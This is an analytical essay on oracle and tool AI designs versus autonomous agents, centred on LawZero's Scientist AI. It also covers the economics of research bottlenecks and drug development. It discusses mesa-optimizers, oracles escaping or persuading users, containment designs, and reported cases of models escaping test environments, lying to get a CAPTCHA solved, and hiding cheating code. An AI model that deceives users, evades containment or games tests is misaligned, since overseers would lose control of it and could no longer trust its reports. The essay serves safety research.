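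One remedy is to have the system, in each round of training, treat the outcome its last forecast produced as fixed and adjust the forecast to match. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions such procedures lead to self-consistent forecasts. In the straight-line example, the forecast would climb from 0.1 to 0.18, then to 0.244, and eventually to 0.5. In the curved example, it would settle at 0.1 if it started just below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it started just above. The fate of the bank would then depend on an arbitrary starting number, even though nobody had picked the forecast for its effects.

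*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes answering with a set of values, and includes a version that does not favor any of the self-fulfilling ones. When a forecast has no influence on the event, the set shrinks to a single number. A bank regulator could learn from a wide set that the outcome depends on what people hear. Another approach, suggested by the analysis in *Joint Scoring Rules*, is to specify people's reaction in the question, for example by asking how likely the bank is to fail if depositors withdraw no more than usual. A forecast affects the outcome only through people's reactions, so fixing the reaction removes the forecast's influence.

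Sometimes, however, people want a forecast to prove wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about warnings. Suppose drug-resistant malaria will reach the next province with probability 0.8 if the ministry hears nothing, and with probability 0.8 − 0.7*p* if it hears a forecast of *p* and acts on it. A forecast of 0.8 reduces the risk to 0.24, so it looks badly wrong afterwards. The only forecast that matches the resulting risk is about 0.47, which leaves the risk nearly twice as high. The self-consistent forecast is less useful here because the ministry needed to know what would happen if it did nothing.

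### Plans whose side effects nobody can judge

An oracle can also do harm through a plan that works. The companion paper describes an oracle that offers people brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills" inside. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, his 2012 answer to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky gives a simpler example, in which an oracle says that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. Its users ask why, but they cannot even check for themselves that the protein will fold into the shape the oracle describes.

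An oracle could do harm without intending to. If the malaria ministry asks only which compound will kill the parasite, the oracle could correctly name one that also damages the patient's liver ten years later. Karnofsky's tool would show some of a plan's likely effects alongside the plan, but a plan has far too many effects to list, so something has to decide which ones the reader sees.

Testing helps somewhat. The companion paper recommends checking a random sample of answers, chosen after the oracle has answered so that it cannot behave well just for the test. If checkers examine 1,000 answers and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 similar answers are wrong. But the proposal covers questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time. The checks provide the least evidence about questions people couldn't answer, which are where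 an oracle would be most valuable.

The companion paper also raises the concern that an oracle could become so important to the economy that nobody would dare turn it off. The economic claim makes the safety claim harder to defend here, because the more a country gains from an oracle's answers, the more it would lose by switching it off over a suspicion that nobody can confirm.

### A goal-seeking process inside the predictor

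Even if developers reward only accurate predictions, the trained model may pursue something else. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes the goal that developers train a model towards from the goal it learns. Hubinger calls a model that does its own optimisation a "mesa-optimizer".

The usual analogy is with evolution. According to *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, evolution favoured people who reproduced, but it gave them a sex drive rather than a desire to reproduce. The drive usually led to reproduction until people invented contraceptives, and then people followed the drive even when it didn't.

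Something similar could happen in a predictor because predicting people often means predicting their plans. To forecast a chess master's next move, a network may have to do some planning itself, and the planning might come to serve an aim other than accuracy. Such a model could predict well throughout training and slant its answers later, when circumstances changed. Not rewarding a model for its effects on the world removes one reason for such an aim to develop, but does not rule it out. Bengio and colleagues accept that a process like this could exist in their Predictor, but argue that dangerous cases would be very rare. A later section examines that argument.

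### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that are meant to be safe even if the oracle would escape given the chance. The first, the counterfactual oracle, can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone for good. An automatic process then waits to see what happens and scores the answer. The reward is

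$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the quantity the question asks about and *S* is a proper scoring rule. *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The oracle would get no reward for flattering people or persuading them to release it, because people can read only the answers for which its reward is already zero. It does best by reporting the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody sees its answer. It would report 0.1 in the straight-line bank example, with no incentive to start a run, and 0.8 in the malaria example, which is the warning the ministry needs.

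However, the forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it. Once the newspaper publishes a 0.1 chance of a run, the true chance is 0.18. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this problem with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the network publicly predicted 6, it made 7.8. Only a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true for that company. The network learned only from predictions that were kept hidden, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the public ones.

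The design is also awkward to run. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after the answer is erased. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, the ministry must have a compound tested without ever learning its name. The ministry also can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced. Since the oracle learns only from hidden answers, it would learn very slowly about anything that takes years to resolve, such as a clinical trial.

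A counterfactual oracle's answers can be any length, so in principle it could propose a theory of how malaria parasites acquire resistance. But the theory would be hard to score. A program can check a forecast of a company's profit against the actual figure, but it has no such figure for a theory, and the scientists who would normally judge the theory aren't allowed to read it. The program could instead score a long list of predictions that the theory makes. However, the experiments with planetary orbits showed that a model can predict well without having found the underlying law. The oracle would therefore be rewarded for accurate predictions, regardless of the quality of its theory.

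The design also assumes that the system is trying to earn its reward. If training has given it some other goal, hiding a few answers may not change its other answers. The forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but only as far as the design makes the model ignore the consequences of its answers. The post adds that an oracle that ignores them entirely is unlikely to arise by default.

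### The low-bandwidth oracle

In the second design, people read every answer, but the oracle can choose only from a short list *L* that they have already judged safe. The reward depends on what happens afterwards. For the question of which company's shares will do best over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1},$$

where |*L*| is the number of companies on the list and *r*(*o*) is the final rank of the company that the oracle chose. The best company earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0. The reward must also be episodic, or the oracle might spell out a dangerous message over many harmless answers.

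The ministry could use the same rule to choose among 32 compounds. The oracle's answer would then contain only five bits of information, which leaves almost no room for persuasion. The oracle also couldn't introduce a technology of its own invention, because the chemists wrote the list. Unlike the counterfactual oracle's safeguard, this protection doesn't depend on the oracle's motives, so it would still limit the damage if an unintended goal had formed during training.

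An oracle's answers can still be self-fulfilling. An oracle that picks a share can be right because investors buy whatever it picks, and one limited to answering "run" or "no run" can still start a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether the oracle gives it. The ministry's question meets this test, at least while the compounds are still being tested in a dish, because parasites don't react to forecasts.

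Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers rules out most of what people might want to ask. Choosing among the ministry's four hundred compounds takes just under nine bits, while a page of English contains thousands. Splitting a long answer between several oracles is risky, because if two of them each supply five bits and nobody can check one half without the other, each could contribute half of a dangerous message. Success is also hard to judge for some questions, such as which research project to fund. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle for the difference between their results. The ministry would have to pay for two projects to score one recommendation.

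A low-bandwidth oracle could help scientists choose from a list of theories they had already written down, but it could not propose a new one or explain its choice. This seriously weakens the economic claim, because new theories are the most ambitious thing an oracle could offer. In *Contest*, a post that offers $1,000 for good questions to put to the two designs, Armstrong concedes that users could no longer ask whatever they liked or clarify terms in a long discussion. He still thinks people could get a surprising amount of good work out of them.

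### Yudkowsky's reply, and truth as the criterion

Karnofsky's tool AI was supposed to make such restrictions unnecessary, because it would only display its recommendation. Yudkowsky replies that much of the problem lies in how to display it. If a chess player asks the computer Deep Blue why it recommends moving a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. A useful tool must select an explanation that a person can follow, and its designers must specify what makes one explanation better than another.

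Yudkowsky considers several things designers might reward the tool for and expects trouble from all of them. One is how accurate the user's beliefs become. In an example he borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the designers instead reward good outcomes, the tool may tell users falsehoods that lead to those outcomes. If they reward happiness, it may persuade people to take drugs.

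Yudkowsky argues that "just make suggestions" is an instruction in English, and that turning it into mathematics brings back many of the problems of building a safe agent, though he doesn't claim that any particular failure is certain. No program can check every possible plan, so its answer will also depend on which plans its search finds easily. People took about thirty years to find a program that could solve any Rubik's Cube position in at most twenty moves, and even that program couldn't always find the shortest solution. A tool might have to do original computer science and write its own code to find better solutions than people have.

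Bengio and colleagues would instead judge answers by their truth, whatever users do next. Training would never reward their Predictor for the consequences of its answers, a requirement they call consequence invariance, so it would receive no reward for the patient's suicide. Like the psychologist in Bengio's comparison, it could still predict the patient's reaction without having any stake in it.

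That is a good answer to the suicide example, but requiring accuracy doesn't determine what to announce about the bank, because either 0.1 or 0.9 would come true if announced. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. In their 2026 design, the Predictor estimates what would follow from each possible announcement. The scaffold around it then uses written criteria that people can inspect to choose among the self-consistent announcements, meaning those that would come true if made. If there are none, it chooses one that comes as close as possible. This is better than leaving the choice to a neural network, but somebody still has to decide which future the criteria should favor, which is easy for a bank run and much harder for an election.

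Explanations are a harder problem. In Scientist AI, training favours explanations that improve the predictions, whether or not they persuade anyone. This should discourage plausible falsehoods, but the explanations could still be as long and hard to follow as Deep Blue's search tree. If developers then reward the system for explanations that people say they understand, the developers are again rewarding it for its effect on the reader, much as Yudkowsky predicted.

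Users could avoid this by asking many narrow questions and accepting only probabilities in reply. The ministry might ask whether a compound will damage the liver, and then whether it will harm pregnant women. An honest oracle would help a great deal with such questions, but the ministry would have to think of them. A model might also have learned something that it cannot express as a statement. Getting a model to report what it has learned is called eliciting latent knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues say their design solves this problem only in part.

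## The case that agents will outperform question-answering systems

Even if LawZero builds an honest oracle with no goals, people might not use it much if agents did the same work faster, cheaper and better. The writer Gwern argues in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they would, for two reasons. First, a person who must approve every step is slow and costly, so users will want to remove the person. Second, a system acts when it decides what to compute, study or test, and Gwern thinks one that learns to make these decisions well will also become better than an oracle at answering questions.

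### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one of its steps gets faster. If people account for a share *h* of the total time, removing them multiplies the speed by

$$\frac{1}{1-h}.$$

Suppose the malaria ministry's oracle works on each question for nine hours, and a chemist then spends an hour reading the answer. The chemist's share of the total time, *h*, is 0.1, and removing the chemist would speed up the process by only 11 per cent. If better chips cut the oracle's time to one hour, removing the chemist would double the speed. If they cut it to six minutes, the process would run eleven times as fast without the chemist. As the oracle gets faster, the hour of reading takes up a larger share of the total time, so removing the chemist yields a larger speedup.

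People can also start to make the results worse. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the human players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

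Gwern adds that customers want results and only tolerate advice. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It replaced this with a system that learned by reinforcement which recommendations led to more reward later. One of the system's developers called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said the new system could lead users towards a different state instead of offering them familiar content. This supports Gwern's commercial point, but it is also a clear case of what LawZero wants to prevent, because the training rewarded the system for changing its users.

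Gwern's account makes even Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a harmless tool, look less like one. Gwern assumes that Google constantly tests variations on its users and keeps those that increase use of the product. Drivers follow the directions, traffic changes, and the results feed back into the next version. Gwern calls such a product a "secret agent". LawZero's rule of consequence invariance would forbid this kind of selection, so a company that followed the rule would have to give up a routine way of improving its products.

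How much this delay matters depends on how long the rest of the work takes. In share trading or defence against hackers, an hour's delay may make an answer worthless. But if each round of the ministry's work includes a three-day test on live parasites, skipping the chemist's hour saves little more than one per cent of the time. The delay is longer if answers arrive on Friday night and nobody reads them until Monday, but the ministry could fix that by hiring a chemist to work weekends.

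*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the same pressure using two costs. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of checking the result stays high because checking takes human time and experience. Past some point, it becomes rational for individual deployers to use systems that nobody has verified, even though the risks fall on everyone. Oracles share this problem, since a ministry that receives a thousand plausible answers a day has the same reason to stop reading them carefully.

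### Why choosing helps a learner

Gwern's argument about intelligence covers choices at several levels. Within a single calculation, a network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep working. During training, it or another program can choose which examples to learn from and how much to adjust to each. Other programs can choose the network's design. A system connected to the world can also choose which experiment to run next.

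A search for a threshold shows the advantage most clearly. Suppose the ministry's chemists have prepared 1,000 doses of a compound, numbered from weakest to strongest, and want the weakest one that kills the parasite. They know that the strongest dose works and that any dose stronger than a working one also works. A learner that picks its own tests starts with dose 500. If the parasites die, the answer is 500 or below, and if they survive, it is above 500. Each test halves the possibilities, and since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, ten tests are enough.

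A passive learner receives results for doses that someone else picked at random. To be certain of the answer, it needs the results for both the weakest dose that works and the dose just below it. If no dose is repeated, this takes 667 results on average, and about 975 for a 95 per cent chance of getting both.

The gap is smaller if a rough answer will do, but it is still large. To narrow the threshold to a range of ten doses, or one per cent of the total, the active learner needs seven tests and the passive one about 200 results. For an error of size *ε*, the numbers grow roughly as

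$$\text{passive: } \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{active: } \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

a comparison that Gwern takes from a 2010 survey by Settles. Ten times more precision costs the passive learner ten times as many results, but costs the active learner only three or four more tests.

This advantage matters where results are expensive and each one helps determine which question to ask next, as in much laboratory work. But the learner in the example needs no goals, because a few lines of ordinary code, or a chemist working by hand, can halve a range. It also needs few rounds of interaction. If each test takes three days, ten tests in a row take a month. The chemists could instead test 31 evenly spaced doses at once, and then 31 more in the gap where the results change from survival to death. That would take 62 tests but only six days. Gwern mentions a similar result from queueing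 theory, where joining the better of two queues greatly reduces the worst delays, and choosing among three or more adds comparatively little. A modest amount of choice can bring most of the benefit, so a system that has to wait for people between rounds may lose less than a comparison of ten tests with 667 would suggest.

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, which makes it a tool, so the best agent cannot be worse than the best tool. This holds for the best possible systems, but not necessarily for the ones developers can train on a budget. Gwern concedes that an agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, can take much more computing power to train, and may need more data overall. The proof also doesn't account for safety, since the set of possible agents includes the ones that broke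 into Hugging Face as well as every tool.

### What a large fixed dataset changes

If somebody has already published the results for all 1,000 doses, the passive learner can look up the answer without choosing which doses to test. Language models are in a similar position for many questions. Their training text is the rich source of answers that Barak describes, and it is far from a random sample. Scientists chose experiments they expected to learn from and mostly wrote up the informative ones, so a model trained on their papers benefits from those choices.

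Gwern's own examples support this. A Go program learns much more from positions in human games than from random boards, because people have already steered the games towards good play. Gwern also admits to having thought that agent-like behaviour inside a tool was a mostly theoretical danger until GPT-3. That early OpenAI language model learned only from a fixed collection of text, yet it imitated agents well. This suggests that a fixed dataset can teach a model a good deal about acting. It also supports LawZero's worry that the model picks up people's goals along with their knowledge.

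Even a very large dataset has few examples of things people avoid doing. Good Go players, for instance, rarely play out a losing "ladder", a long chase across the board whose outcome they can foresee. Programs that learn only from their games can therefore respond badly when an opponent starts one. Each mistake leads to a position even less like the training data, which causes further mistakes. Errors are less likely to compound in an oracle that answers separate questions, because each question starts afresh, but it would still be unreliable about anything people had avoided trying. Gwern thinks this makes a tool unsafe in its own way, since it may fail badly outside routine use.

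Records of what other people did can also mislead. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, notes that watching others may not provide the causal information needed to learn to make decisions. Suppose doctors give a strong malaria drug only to the sickest patients, and their notes don't record how sick each patient was. The drug will appear to kill people, and more notes like these will not correct that impression, but giving the drug to patients chosen at random would. An oracle could learn the drug's real effect from a published trial, or recommend that somebody run one, but the information has to come from someone who intervened. The report says it is still an open question when other people's experience is enough for an AI to learn to plan and act.

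AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, shows how much a system can gain by producing its own data. It first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, which raised it from professional to superhuman strength and led it to positions that no human game contained. But a computer can play millions of games of Go quickly and can always determine who won. It can check a computer program or a formal proof almost as easily. A malaria trial takes years and cannot be repeated a million times, so agents' advantage in gathering data should be greatest in mathematics and software and much smaller in medicine.

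### When the best advice is to let the machine act

Armstrong gives a different reason to expect tools to turn into agents in the post *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose the ministry asks a tool for the best plan to rid the country of malaria, using only the money, staff and equipment that the ministry controls. The ministry also controls the tool, which may be more capable than anyone on the staff. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues the goal. This might happen without being an explicit part of the plan, if officials are to consult the tool so often and follow its advice so closely that it is in effect running the programme.

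One commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited task and then stop would not create an agent that carried on. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. Others doubted that much could be inferred about real systems from such a simple example, since existing tools have not made themselves into agents. Armstrong agreed that the real question was how far the example generalises, and had introduced the argument as fairly weak.

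The title is misleading, because the argument does not require a system to want anything. An honest predictor with no goals could estimate, perhaps correctly, that malaria would fall by 30 per cent if officials kept approving each step and by 50 per cent if software ran the programme. A ministry that cared only about malaria would then have a good reason to hand over control, without any fault in the predictor. Narrow questions largely avoid the problem, since a ranking of four hundred compounds would not include a proposal about who should run a programme. The danger arises when people ask for whole plans, which is also when an oracle would save them the most thought.

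### Whether hard tasks produce drive

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the stronger claim that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven and more like agents, whether or not anyone intends it. Developers reward success and keep whatever produces it, rather than writing the abilities in by hand, and persistence produces success on long tasks. A system that looks for another copy of a missing file will finish more tasks than one that gives up.

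Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples. OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. Users of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it cheated on programming tasks and sometimes hid the code that did the cheating. In all three cases, people had set the model a task to complete, so the examples are good evidence about agents but weaker evidence about a system trained only to estimate probabilities.

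The argument could still apply to an oracle, because answering a hard question is also a task. If developers reward a model for proving difficult theorems, they reward it for trying another approach when one fails, even if it only produces text. Nobody has established whether persistence within a proof leads to preferences about anything outside it. If it does, an oracle trained this way would have the drive its designers hoped to avoid. This possibility is a reason for LawZero to avoid such rewards, even if its system reasons somewhat less well without them.

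An agent can be very persistent while following the rules, so the low cheating rates that Gray Swan found in some capable agents don't rule out strong persistence. Because customers pay for persistence, developers have good commercial reasons to preserve it while training away cheating.

### Google DeepMind's assessment

Genewein and colleagues agree with Gwern's economic argument but not with the strongest version of his argument about intelligence. They think a high level of intelligence can in theory be separated from agency, with oracles and Scientist AI as ways to do it, and that AI may not strictly need to be agentic to perform at a superhuman level. But they argue that human feedback is slow and expensive, both in training and in supervising a finished system, and they expect the systems with the greatest impact to combine superhuman abilities with full autonomy.

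The report doesn't measure this pressure or say how large a performance gap would be needed to overcome people's reasons for caution. Its prediction is a judgement from a company that develops agents, though the rest of the industry's behaviour fits the prediction well.

The report also discusses an agent rewarded only for learning, which would choose whichever action it expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Genewein and colleagues expect such an agent to avoid irreversible changes, and to favour cooperation because sharing knowledge doesn't use it up. This design would keep the advantages of active learning without making money or territory a goal. The system would still be an agent, however, and its reward alone would not stop it from experimenting on patients without their consent.

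### How an oracle could keep up

The best answer to Gwern is that choosing a computation is different from having a goal in the world. For every word it processes, a transformer chooses how much weight to give each of the other words. This mechanism, called attention, is one of Gwern's main examples of useful action, but it doesn't give the network a preference about malaria policy. The same is true of a program that picks informative training examples from a fixed collection. Developers can score all these choices by how much they improve the accuracy of predictions, without considering what the predictions later cause.

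Bengio and colleagues propose a similar limit. They would allow their system to use tools, such as databases and simulations, only when this reduces the error in its answer to the current question. The Predictor could use the results as information, but developers could not use them to train it to influence the world through its tool calls. If a learned component picks the tools, developers must define its success as better prediction. These rules allow most of Gwern's list, but they exclude learning from the effects of one's own outputs, as YouTube's system did. Developers could add results that arrive after deployment to the data for the Predictor's next training run, but could not use them to reward the current version. The system would therefore learn from its own experience in large, infrequent steps.

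A scaffold could make the remaining choices. In the dose search, it would ask the Predictor how likely each dose is to work and pick the one whose chance is closest to 50%. A chemist would run the test, and the scaffold would add the result to its next question and repeat the process. The Predictor would only estimate probabilities, and anyone could read the rule that selected the doses. This works well when people can write down a good rule. Gwern would answer that learned rules usually beat handwritten ones, and much of AI's recent history supports this. The complete system would also be an agent of a kind, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such scaffolds to future work. The scaffold therefore recovers much of the lost capability, but partly by doing things their safety argument doesn't cover.

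Bengio also expects a model of causes to cope better with new situations than a model that imitates people. LawZero compares its Predictor to a set of scientific theories, which describe the mechanisms at work. Asked about a new malaria drug, an imitator produces what a chemist would probably write, whereas a model that understands how the parasite pumps out drugs could work out whether it will pump out this one. If the approach succeeds, it would fill some of the gaps that weaken learners trained on fixed data. But the networks trained on planetary orbits often failed to learn the mechanism, and Bengio and colleagues treat the claim that training will favor causal explanations as an assumption that needs testing. The comparison with imitators also leaves out the leading agents of 2026, which have had extensive reinforcement learning on top of imitation, so a predictor could beat a pure imitator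 and still lose to them.

### What developers have tested at scale

Large experiments support part of each side's case. Every large language model uses attention, which confirms that choosing computations helps, even without any reward for changing the world. AlphaGo's self-play confirmed that a system can gain a great deal from data it generates itself, and teams of agents have since produced original mathematics. These results don't show how a goalless predictor would have performed with the same computing power and a good scaffold, because LawZero has not yet reported training one. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers on the design and its motivation, along with one experimental study, which tested whether existing models detect when researchers tamper with their internal activity. The study did not compare predictors with agents.

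The first evidence may come in 2027, when LawZero plans to demonstrate working products, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). LawZero started with $40 million from donors, far less than the budgets of the companies it would have to match. In an April 2026 interview with Bengio, Rob Wiblin reported critics' concern that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to equal.

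LawZero's first product will be a guardrail for other companies' agents, not a competitor to them. It will estimate whether an agent is about to do harm and block the action if the risk is too high. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published the interview, describes this as a stopgap, with more ambitious uses to follow. The guardrail is a sensible response to the economic half of Gwern's argument, because one that works in milliseconds removes much of the delay of waiting for a person. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that using AI to check AI can create false confidence when both have the same blind spots. LawZero trains its system differently, which might help, but the guardrail and the agent would still learn from much of the same human writing. LawZero could measure how often they miss the same danger as soon as it has a working guardrail.

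## The case that knowledge is not what holds innovation back

Oracles and agents would both disappoint their supporters if thinking is not the slow part of innovation. A new drug or machine also needs experiments, equipment, regulatory approval and people willing to use it, and an AI that only answers questions provides none of these. Several economists therefore expect even a brilliant research AI to speed up progress much less than people might expect from its intelligence.

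### The slowest steps set the pace

Suppose that a share *s* of the time in a research project goes on steps that AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for parasites to grow, and that the rest runs *k* times faster. A project that used to take one year now takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* years, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+\frac{1-s}{k}}.$$

This is the general form of Amdahl's law, the rule behind Gwern's argument for removing the person. If the malaria ministry's chemists spend 60 per cent of their time on the slow steps, an oracle that makes everything else ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of only 1.56. An infinitely fast oracle would speed it up by a factor of 1.67, which is about 7 per cent more.

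Economists call the slow steps bottlenecks or weak links. The usual example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. The quality of the other parts could not make up for the seals. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses this example to explain the work of the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This example is weaker evidence about oracles than about ordinary computers, because choosing hypotheses is one of an oracle's purposes.

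Benjamin Jones, of the Kellogg School of Management, applies the same idea to research budgets. In the model that Jones (2025) sets out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a laboratory can move money from one task to another as prices change. If tasks that take up a share *x* of its spending become free and instant, its rate of progress rises, under the model's main example of strong bottlenecks, by a factor of

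$$\frac{1}{(1-x)^2}.$$

About a third of research spending goes on things other than people. If AI made all of that third infinitely productive, progress would run 2.25 times faster. Amdahl's law gives only 1.5 for the same change. The laboratory gets the other factor of 1.5 by spending the money it saves on the remaining tasks. But much of that third pays for buildings, microscopes and materials, which intelligence can't replace. If AI could do only half of that third, progress would run 1.44 times faster.

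The gains are much larger when AI also does researchers' work. With infinitely productive machines throughout the laboratory, automating a quarter of researchers' tasks would make progress four times faster, and automating 90 per cent would make it 225 times faster. The share of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. An oracle could read, rank, forecast and propose, but it couldn't handle physical samples. Suppose it did 60 per cent of researchers' tasks at no cost while the equipment stayed the same. Since people account for two-thirds of spending, *x* would be 0.4 and progress would be about 2.8 times faster.

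These figures depend on how strong the bottlenecks are. Benjamin Jones relies on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the median field had bottlenecks of about this strength. That study measured the effect of varying the people on a team, and machines might behave differently. Jones also expects large differences between fields. A superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, but it might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly.

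### Removing experiments instead of speeding them up

The best reply to this argument is that a good theory can make some experiments unnecessary. Engineers can calculate the loads on a bridge, so they don't have to build a hundred bridges to find one that stands. If the ministry's oracle worked out which shapes of molecule the parasite can pump out, the chemists could skip every compound with one of those shapes.

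Suppose a theory lets the chemists drop half of the experiments that took 60 per cent of their time. The experiments now take 0.3 of a year. If the other work runs ten times faster, the project takes 0.34 of a year, 2.9 times faster than before. The maximum speedup, with an infinitely fast oracle, rises from 1.67 times to 3.33 times. Halving the experiments saves far more time here than any further speedup of the other work could.

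Nobody knows how far the slow share could fall. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on knowledge work, notes that the published estimates come from studies of how people spend their time now, and none measures the minimum the work requires. A time sheet would show the same hours for an experiment that a laboratory had to run as for one it ran only because it lacked the theory to predict the result.

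This reply has a limit, which Benjamin Jones described in his review of a 2021 report by Tom Davidson on whether AI could cause explosive growth. Jones's *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* notes that infinitely many theories fit any finite set of facts, and that surprising new facts have often overturned the simplest one. If an AI needed a bigger Large Hadron Collider to choose between its theories, people would wait a long time for the answer. A theory must also pass many experiments before anyone will trust it enough to skip the next one. Researchers would therefore start skipping experiments sooner in fields with plenty of published data than in new ones.

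### One drug, from target to approval

Medicine is a hard test for the economic claim because the steps in developing a drug are slow, regulated and well documented. The table follows a drug like the ministry's, using 2000 to 2018 data on anti-infective drugs in the United States from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). The data leave out the first step, and the last column is a judgement about what an oracle could change.

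| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost per candidate | Candidates that pass | What better knowledge could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and a compound | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Most of the time and most of the failures |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | $9.4m | 68% | Some of the time, by removing tests |
| Phase I: safety, about 70 people per trial | 13 | $2.8m | 66% | Failures, but little of the time |
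| Phase II: first evidence that it works, about 240 people | 22 | $22.3m | 50% | Failures, and perhaps the size of the trial |
| Phase III: confirmation, about 575 people | 22 | $41.6m | 74% | Some failures, but little of the time |
| Regulator's review | 15 | $2.6m | 94% | Very little |

The stages add up to 8.6 years. Trials and review take 70 per cent of that, so *s* = 0.7 in the bottleneck formula. Even if an oracle made all the laboratory and animal tests instant, the drug would reach patients only 1.43 times as fast.

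The formula measures speed, but most of the money is spent on candidates that fail. Only 15.5 per cent of candidates that enter the laboratory stage win approval, so the cost of each approved drug includes the cost of testing about six and a half candidates. Including failures raises the average cost of developing an anti-infective from $109 million to $251 million, and the cost of tying up capital during development raises it to $379 million. For all drugs, the average rises from $173 million to $516 million and then to $879 million.

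An oracle that predicted failure could save much of this without shortening any trial. Suppose it steered chemists away from drugs that would not work, and this raised the Phase II pass rate from 50 to 80 per cent. A quarter of candidates would then win approval, and the ministry would save about $52 million per approved drug, a fifth of the cost when failures are included. Patients would still wait 8.6 years for any particular drug, but the same budget would pay for more drugs.

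Newer figures leave even more room for improvement. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) examined 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023 and found that only 6.7 per cent of drugs entering Phase I reached the market, down from 7.9 per cent three years earlier. According to Norstella's summary of the same data, 47 per cent passed Phase I, 28 per cent passed Phase II and 55 per cent passed Phase III. Regulators then approved 92 per cent of the drugs that companies submitted. Far more drugs failed in trials than were rejected by regulators, and the largest losses came in Phase II, when researchers find out whether a drug works.

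Drug failures complicate the claim that knowledge isn't the bottleneck. A drug that is safe but ineffective has often failed because researchers misunderstood the disease. Trials are slow, but companies need so many partly because nobody can predict the results.

So far AI has helped drugs more in Phase I trials, the easier stage, than in Phase II. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, looks at small companies' programmes whose use of AI the institute had verified. In the latest three years 75 per cent of them passed Phase I, far more than comparable programmes without AI, but they did no better than their peers in Phase II. The sample is small, and success rates across the industry have not changed. If 75 per cent of drugs across the industry passed Phase I and later success rates stayed at Citeline's levels, the share reaching the market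 would rise from 6.7 to 10.6 per cent.

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, describes the same pattern in an earlier set of molecules: nearly 90 per cent passed Phase I, and about 40 per cent, the usual rate, passed Phase II. It also cites a sceptical explanation from Bender and colleagues, that most AI-derived programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely, so AI may explain little of the Phase I success.

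Either way, most of these companies used AI to design a molecule against a target that biologists already knew, and fewer used it to find the target. The results are therefore weak evidence about an oracle that could explain a disease, which is what would help most in Phase II and what LawZero hopes to build.

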